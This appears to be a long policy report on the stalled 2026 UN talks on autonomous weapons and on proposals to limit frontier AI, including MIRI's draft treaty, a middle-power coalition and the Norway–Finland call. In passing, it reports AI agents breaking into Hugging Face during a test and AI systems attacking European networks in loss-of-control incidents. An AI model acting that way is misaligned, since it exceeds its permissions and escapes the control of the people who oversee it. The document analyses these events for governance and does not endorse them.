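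### Voluntary rules lose support too

In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 countries later endorsed. Endorsing governments agree that their armed forces should test their systems, train the people who use them, review whether new weapons are lawful, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons and is not legally binding. Its defenders can reasonably argue that armies could adopt these practices at once, while a treaty might take years and leave out the armies that matter most.

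A separate series of summits on responsible military AI produced voluntary declarations. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes how support for them shrank. China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. The United States and more than 60 other countries supported the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

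These refusals weaken the case for giving up binding rules to keep the major powers involved, because those powers would not sign even the voluntary text in Spain.

Developers can also set their own limits, but a government may find another supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, barring it from business with military contractors. Anthropic had refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models were reliable enough. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's head of national security argued that the deal kept the company's models out of weapons because it allowed only cloud use, whereas an autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself.

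### The September text

The CCW's expert group had three years, ending in 2026, to agree on a "set of elements" for an instrument. It adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, affirms that complying with the laws of war requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

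The United States and Russia insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. Human Rights Watch lists what the final version left out:

- References to the design and development of the weapons.
- All international law other than the laws of war, and therefore human rights law.
- Ethical considerations.
- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

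These cuts removed much of what would have been new. A weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already unlawful, so restricting it adds little. A duty to make weapons predictable and explainable would have given engineers a standard to meet before an army used the weapon, and could have ruled out some machine learning systems. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, which could have restored the missing provisions. But under the CCW's rules, Russia or the United States could have removed them again.

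### Five days in November

The review conference of 16–20 November had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted a proposal for quick negotiations. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

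| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Final decision | Work in 2027 and 2028 | An instrument whose legal status is undecided |

On the first day, Russia blocked the conference from adopting its agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the talks into informal closed sessions. These could continue without Russia's agreement to the agenda, but campaigners could not watch or speak. Campaigners suspected Russia of trying to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

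Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of the final night. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

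At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone.

The final decision gives the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. Any state can block that recommendation.

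Much of the wording repeats the 2021 mandate, which also required the experts to "elaborate, by consensus". The new mandate does at least specify a single instrument and a date, and it requires the experts to address legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International after leading the campaign against nuclear weapons, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

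According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters conceded so much because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts' mandate had run out, so without a new decision the CCW might have held no further talks on the subject. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than Brazil, which gave it a stronger bargaining position even though it had far fewer allies.

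### The positions of China and the European states

News reports on the conference differ on which states wanted binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report that China, Iran and European states said they supported or were open to a new protocol. The same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that resisted a binding law. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, that Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, and that Britain resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel.

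For France and Germany, the two versions conflict less than they seem to. Both countries had supported a two-part rule in 2022, so they could favour new rules in November 2026 without insisting that all of them be binding.

China's position is harder to determine. In 2025 Mediafax's *ONU*, citing Reuters, listed China with the United States, Russia and India among the countries that prefer national rules or existing law. But Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

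China's papers for the CCW explain some of this ambiguity. In 2018 China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention at any point, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve through learning in ways people do not expect. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, which it defined in much the same way. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could support such a ban and give up almost nothing. Its willingness to accept a protocol therefore reveals little until it says which weapons the protocol should cover.

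### The case for leaving the CCW

The clearest benefit of leaving would be speed. Bonnie Docherty, now a senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munitions talks took about that long from the first Oslo conference to Dublin. Supporters could also use a majority vote to adopt the provisions they lost in September, such as the duty to make weapons predictable.

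Supporters of consensus hope that the major powers will respect rules they helped to write. But the United States or Russia could spend two years weakening a protocol and then decline to join it.

The CCW also leaves out at least 65 UN members. On the last day of the November conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members. A General Assembly process would include these countries. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible forum if the CCW could not agree, according to Anews. Opponents could attend and propose amendments there but could not stop a vote.

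### Why no state has taken the lead

Negotiations have enough government support to begin. The 76 governments that now support them outnumber the 50 that took full part in the 1996 Ottawa conference and the 46 that backed a cluster munitions treaty in Oslo in 2007. Norway started the Oslo Process even though the CCW had agreed to continue expert discussions, much as the CCW did in 2026.

The coalition also has experience. Of the seven states behind the one-year proposal, all but Panama helped to lead at least one of the three earlier bans. But it lacks a government willing to host and pay for the talks. Norway called in October for "a strong negotiation mandate", but there is no sign that it has offered to repeat its earlier role. No government appears to have announced a standalone process since 21 November.

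Military utility is probably a large part of the explanation. European governments gave up cluster munitions when few of them expected a major war. They are now rearming against Russia, and the fighting in Ukraine has shown how useful drones are. A drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its radio link is clearly valuable to an army that expects to face Russian forces. The states most likely to organise a treaty, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, have less need of these weapons and little power to change the plans of states that want them.

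Governments whose armies fight alongside American forces would also need something like Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty. Such a provision would be harder to write for autonomous weapons, because an allied officer can find out whether an aircraft is carrying cluster bombs but may not know how much of the targeting in a shared command system is autonomous.

The campaign has also had trouble explaining what is wrong with the weapons. In 2021 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared it with the campaigns on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that it had copied a strategy from those cases without adapting it to a different kind of problem, and was unlikely to obtain a binding treaty that way. Unlike a landmine, autonomy was a function rather than a recognisable object, and its victims were still mostly hypothetical.

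Rosert and Sauer had earlier urged campaigners to put human dignity first. Warnings that machines will hit civilians become less convincing as the machines improve. The objection to letting a machine decide to kill does not depend on its accuracy, and it applies to soldiers as well as civilians. Carpenter notes that disagreement over such arguments has made it easier for reluctant governments to divide activists.

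The dignity argument, however, is less familiar in the laws of war than the rules on civilians and unnecessary suffering, and many people may not see why being killed by an algorithm is worse than being killed by an artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away. The two-part rule uses both arguments, since its ban on unpredictable weapons mainly protects civilians and its ban on targeting people rests partly on dignity.

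Evidence of harm may now strengthen the campaign. Løvold cites reports from August 2026 of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But a wound from a drone that chose its own target looks the same as one from a drone under remote control. Investigators could not tell them apart from hospital records alone, and would need the weapon's software or its operator's testimony. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an attack. Until investigators can establish this more reliably, states can deny using autonomous weapons, and campaigners will find it harder to stigmatise the weapons.

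## 2023–2026: calls for limits on frontier AI and plans for a coalition of states

Campaigners began asking governments to limit frontier AI in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank working in the United States and Europe, asked developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose the pause if companies refused, but no government did. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park in Britain that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no limits. Campaigners have since asked for a treaty and researchers have drafted possible texts, but by mid-November 2026 no government appeared to have proposed negotiating one.

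### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. It called for strong enforcement but left governments to decide what to prohibit. Its suggestions included keeping AI out of nuclear command, banning its use for mass surveillance, and banning systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

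These examples combine bans on uses with bans on capabilities. A government can forbid a use, such as mass surveillance, and punish violators. A ban on a capability is harder to apply because a developer may discover what a system can do only after training it.

That same week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. About six weeks before the campaign's deadline, there was no sign of negotiations on red lines.

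The Rome Declaration of July 2026 dealt with the narrower subject of AI and nuclear weapons, on which the major powers had already made a concession. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not provide for verification.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that research on controlling AI has fallen far behind research on making it more capable. He would not restrict other AI development, including for defence. He also rejects the slowdown that some company leaders proposed in September 2026, arguing that it would only delay the danger (Miotti, *Superintelligent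 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

Some politicians have taken up the demand. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the country to lead the effort for an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, had already asked Britain to lead on a moratorium (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). He argues that even the leading military powers could lose control of armed forces that depend on AI, so none of them has an interest in an unrestrained race. Neither government has adopted these proposals as policy.

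The Future of Life Institute has asked for measures that countries could take without waiting for a treaty. After the UN meetings of September 2026, its president called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Even a country with no AI developers could use that last measure, because the excluded companies would lose customers there.

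### The binding treaty that already exists

Governments have written one legally binding treaty on AI, but it limits very little frontier development. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that September.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Parties must assess risks, keep records that let people challenge decisions, and provide remedies for violations. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself.

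The exemptions matter more for frontier AI:

- Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security.
- It does not cover national defence.
- It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Parties must address the risks from private companies, but may choose other measures instead of applying the convention's obligations to them directly.

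A company training a more capable model in its own data centre would therefore usually fall outside the convention until it tested or released the model. The convention shows that governments can agree on binding rules on AI's effects on people's rights. A limit on frontier AI would have to cover the training, research and military work that the convention leaves out.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

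The most detailed design for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why their draft starts with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but could not restrain anyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

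MIRI's *Summary* describes 15 articles, under which an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions unanimously. This is again the consensus rule, but with only two members it gives a veto only to the countries whose participation the design requires. Other countries would join later and have little power over the text unless the Council admitted them as members. A technical body would track chips and monitor training day to day.

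The draft limits the total number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits would stop developers from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

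Inspectors cannot see a calculation from outside, so the draft regulates the chips that perform it. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. This rule supports the limits on training by making banned models slow to train on uninspected chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By a rough calculation that assumes half that speed, a cluster just small enough to avoid inspection could reach the monitoring threshold, above which training requires approval, in two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the prohibited level.

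Finding existing chips would require sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored training run on site, and the technical body could pause it.

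Limits on chips would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today could fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

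A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond to an inquiry. The Council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If other methods failed, members could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, and the Council would review whether each attack was necessary and proportionate.

Scher and colleagues accept that the draft would also require large sacrifices from its leading members, including useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon. They suggest that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. MIRI also argues that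 the agreement could work without every country, provided that its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing.

### A treaty to put pressure on the major powers

Under a competing proposal, middle powers would form an agreement to try to stop the race to superintelligence, without assuming that any major power would help at first. These states cannot win the race, and they have little say in whether the winner keeps control of its AI or respects their independence.

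The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's economy and its population. Countries could sign before then without cutting off trade or provoking a confrontation while the group was still weak. This reduces the risk of going first, a risk that can stop a coalition from forming.

Once the agreement took effect, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. A country could regain this trade by joining and accepting verification of its own AI work, possibly under rules like MIRI's. Each new member would leave the remaining non-members with fewer suppliers and customers. The plan depends on this pressure eventually bringing in a major power, whose rivals would then risk isolation if they stayed out.

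The agreement would also set red lines for AI research, each with a penalty fixed in advance. If a major power outside the treaty crossed the first line by using AI to automate too much of its AI research, all the members would tighten their export controls on the same day. If the research continued, they would move to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would make the response predictable and spread any retaliation across the group.

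As a last resort, coalition members would use force. They would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves before anyone finished building superintelligence. This claim is legally doubtful because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a group of states cannot expand that right against a non-member by agreeing among themselves.

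The landmine, cluster munition and nuclear bans relied on stigma and left non-members free to trade. This agreement would instead punish countries that had never accepted its rules. It is also designed with timing in mind, because a major power that expects to reach superintelligence soon may accept enormous temporary losses to get there.

### When the limits would end

Governments might be more willing to accept limits if they knew when those limits would end. MIRI's draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving control problems and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence.

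Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He assumed a limit on training computation signed by NATO's members and China, with some weaker developers outside it.

Each possible test for relaxing the limit has a flaw. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but developers could prepare to race as soon as it passed. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgement on unemployment or national security. A period without serious AI accidents would be little evidence of how safe more powerful systems are, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

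Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years, and during that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties failed to agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

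A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, so the limit might lapse without AI having become any safer. Finke considers letting a smaller group of parties approve the conditions, which would make such obstruction harder but give the remaining parties less control.

The two designs also differ on withdrawal. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, so that the other members can make sure the departing country no longer has the means to build superintelligence. Finke proposes four months' notice and would allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one.

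### Norway and Finland's call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement on 21 September 2026 that is the closest governments have come to a coalition on frontier AI. During a test that summer, agents run by the American company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre said the initiative was a response to concerns that people inside AI companies had raised about their own technology.

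*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of Finland, asks companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability levels.

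Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and from the European Commission supported the call at its launch. The call is not binding and does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also does not ask anyone to slow down or stop. Even if governments created the institution, crossing a threshold would start a discussion, whereas MIRI's draft would make crossing it illegal.

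The United States, China, India, Britain and France did not sign. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle AI and compared people who worry about it to those who warn about climate change, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. He also rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. China is less hostile to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but cooperation does not require a limit on development. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian-language news report, says the United States and China have both rejected calls to slow down, though it does not quote a Chinese official.

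Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, and in late October Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting that drew leaders from 31 countries. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested countries will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a trial scheme, modelled on aviation, for reporting accidents and near misses (The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

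Other governments have preferred voluntary arrangements. On 9 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to sign a statement promising to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

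Norway wants to develop AI as well as restrain it. On 12 November it agreed with Britain to explore closer work on testing advanced AI, computing infrastructure and AI for their armed forces, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two aims are compatible if Norway only wants safer development, but the work with Britain would be harder to reconcile with a strict limit on computing power.

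### Whether any government has taken Canada's part

Canada and Norway started the landmine and cluster munition treaties by asking governments to agree on a ban by a fixed date. By mid-November 2026, no government had made a similar request for frontier AI. Norway and Finland had gathered supporters and arranged further talks, but they had not published a draft treaty, set a deadline or said what a treaty should forbid. Canada had signed their call but was not leading a process of its own.

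Støre of Norway and Stubb of Finland are also trying to bring the major powers in, whereas Canada and Norway took their earlier campaigns out of forums where those powers could block them. Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he told Politico that the choice should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN. Enikos' *AI*, a Greek summary of that interview, reports that Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the initiative. The United States belongs to both groups and China to the G20.

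Their supporters would also be too few to activate the middle-power agreement, even if they all wanted to join. By a rough estimate, the 20 countries that launched the call have about 15 percent of the world economy but 6 percent of its population. Without India, China or the United States, reaching 20 percent of the population would require adding roughly all of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. The coalition would have to offer those countries something they want from AI, as well as protection from its dangers. The Norwegian and Finnish text reflects part of this problem in calling for oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

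## Whether a treaty without the United States and China could limit frontier AI

Countries other than the United States and China have little frontier AI to give up, so a treaty among them would have to influence American and Chinese developers from outside. Such influence looks possible over some uses of AI, but much harder to exert over the race to build superintelligence.

### How frontier AI compares with the banned weapons

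| Feature | Landmines and cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands of recorded casualties a year | Survivors of 1945 and of testing | Some from misuse, none yet from superintelligence |
| Definable object | Yes | Yes | Only through a proxy, such as training computation |
| Civilian value | None | None in warheads, much in reactors | Very large |
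| Developers | Arms makers that sell to governments | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies that sell to the public |
| Verification | Weak, but a banned weapon in a depot is clear evidence | Difficult, with decades of experience | Untried, though inspectors could count chips |
| Harm one holdout can do | Mostly local | Global | Possibly global, and to itself as well |

AI has started to cause recorded harm. According to an open letter to European leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, AI systems attacked European computer systems this year in loss-of-control incidents. But a hacked server does not shock people as much as an amputee does, and systems that do not exist yet have no victims to photograph.

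Negotiators could define a banned AI model by the number of calculations used to train it, as MIRI's draft does. The cluster munitions treaty also relied on somewhat arbitrary numbers, such as a minimum weight of four kilograms. But those numbers described the weapon itself, and a bomblet's weight is just as useful a measure ten years later. The number of training calculations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

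The largest difference between landmines and frontier AI may be that frontier AI has civilian value. When a country gave up landmines, nobody outside its army lost anything, and most armies had other ways to protect a position. A limit on frontier AI could deprive hospitals, software firms and schools of something they want and have no obvious substitute for.

Private ownership of AI computing capacity could help or hurt a coalition. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Unlike an army, these companies need foreign customers, suppliers and staff, and a coalition could restrict their access to all three. But they can lobby against a treaty and build their data centres outside the coalition.

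Treaty inspectors can enter only countries that accept them, so a coalition without the United States and China would have no right to inspect data centres in either country. It would have to rely on sales records, satellite images and informants. Scher and colleagues point out that even good methods of detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and a major power outside the treaty would have no reason to hide what it was doing.

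### Why one holdout matters more

Harm from landmines adds up country by country. Suppose ten countries each lay mines that injure 100 people a year. If eight stop and the other two don't increase their use, casualties fall by 80 percent. A ban that only some countries join still reduces harm roughly in proportion to its membership, although the countries that stay out may be the ones that lay the most mines.

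A single uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers could each build one, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If these chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Stopping four of the developers would cut the risk to 10 percent, which is a very good result for a partial ban. But if each developer has an 80 percent chance of losing control, stopping four would cut the risk only from nearly 100 percent to 80 percent.

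The gain is also smaller if the developers use similar methods and so tend to fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, either all five would lose control or none would, and stopping four would not reduce the risk.

Partial bans on superintelligence can therefore be useful. They make more sense to someone who thinks each developer is fairly safe than to MIRI, which thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome. But a treaty without the United States and China would stop few or none of the five developers.

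A holdout might be easier to persuade on superintelligence than on landmines. It keeps whatever advantage its landmines give, but it would suffer along with everyone else if it lost control of its own AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this into an argument against racing to build superintelligence. The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. The paper argues that, on those assumptions, a race raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

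A government that accepted this argument would have a selfish reason to stop, and nobody would need to shame it. It might still fear that its rival disagreed, so many researchers want the two leading powers to verify each other's restraint.

### Twenty-nine months

The landmine treaty took effect in March 1999, about 29 months after Canada invited governments in October 1996 to sign one. The later bans took longer. The cluster munitions ban took about 41 months from the first Oslo conference, and the nuclear ban took 49 months from the General Assembly's mandate.

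Landmines changed very little in 29 months. AI capabilities have no agreed unit, but one common measure is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR, an American group that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three months since 2024. Other recent estimates are closer to four months. The table shows how each rate would change the length of task a system could complete, if it could handle a one-day task when negotiations began.

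| Doubling time | Doublings in 29 months | Task length when the treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.1 | 18 working days |
| 4 months | 7.3 | About 150 working days |
| 3 months | 9.7 | About 800 working days, or over three years |

These figures assume a trend that may not continue, and danger does not rise in proportion to task length. But AI hardware is also growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it doubles every seven months and would grow about 18-fold during a negotiation as long as the landmine one.

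A fixed limit on training computation would also weaken before it took effect. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, developers would need about a fourteenth of the computation to train an equally capable model 29 months later.

Governments could shorten the delay. Of the landmine treaty's 29 months, 14 passed before it opened for signature and the other 15 went on ratification. The treaty let states apply its main prohibitions provisionally before it took effect, and an AI treaty could do the same. Negotiators could also require fewer ratifications, or let a technical body lower the limits without a new treaty. These changes would not help much if the main developers were outside the treaty, because it would still not bind them.

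### What middle powers control

Middle powers own little of the computing capacity that a treaty would limit. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union at 5 percent. It also counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the six other G7 countries combined.

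These counts add up to less than a tenth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates exist worldwide, so the shares are approximate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a different method and gets similar results. It puts China's share at about 11 percent today and assumes that in 2031 Europe will have 5 percent and the rest of the world, excluding the United States and China, another 11 percent. Even if every country except the United States and China joined a treaty, it would cover only about a sixth of the world's compute in 2031.

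The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. A government can regulate a data centre on its territory regardless of who owns the chips inside, but the owner can usually move the computing work to another country.

Chip-making gives middle powers much more leverage, because TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the capacity that will exist a year from now has not been made yet. Cutting off new chips would therefore slow developers within months. An embargo on ASML's machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep using the machines it has until they needed parts.

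It is uncertain whether the governments concerned would use this leverage. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington a say in where they go. The Finnish president's list of original signatories to the Norwegian and Finnish call for oversight of frontier AI includes the Netherlands but not Japan or South Korea, which also make essential chips and materials.

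Most writers on the subject want to use this leverage to obtain frontier AI, not to stop it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) concludes that a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of the cheap ones. Forethought, a research group, suggests a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier AI. It also suggests that allies might later demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

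A government cannot easily use the same leverage to bargain both for access to the best AI models and for an end to building them. Dutch or Japanese leaders would have to decide which they wanted more.

Talent gives other countries less leverage than it first appears to. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to Abecassis and colleagues. But that count includes people who left years ago for American companies, and their home governments cannot order them to stop their work. Abecassis and colleagues want to attract them back to build a joint frontier model, which would reduce dependence on the United States but add another developer for a treaty to restrain. They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

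Market access may be more useful. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers, including India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members, should open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. There is some evidence that economic threats can change US policy. When Trump threatened to take Greenland and put tariffs on countries that objected, Europe prepared its own trade measures and financial markets reacted badly, and he settled for a security pact.

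Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* finds more examples of weakness than of defiance. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite, but the article describes the response nine months later as "distinctly patchy". Brazil, South Africa and India doubted Canada's authority to lead them.

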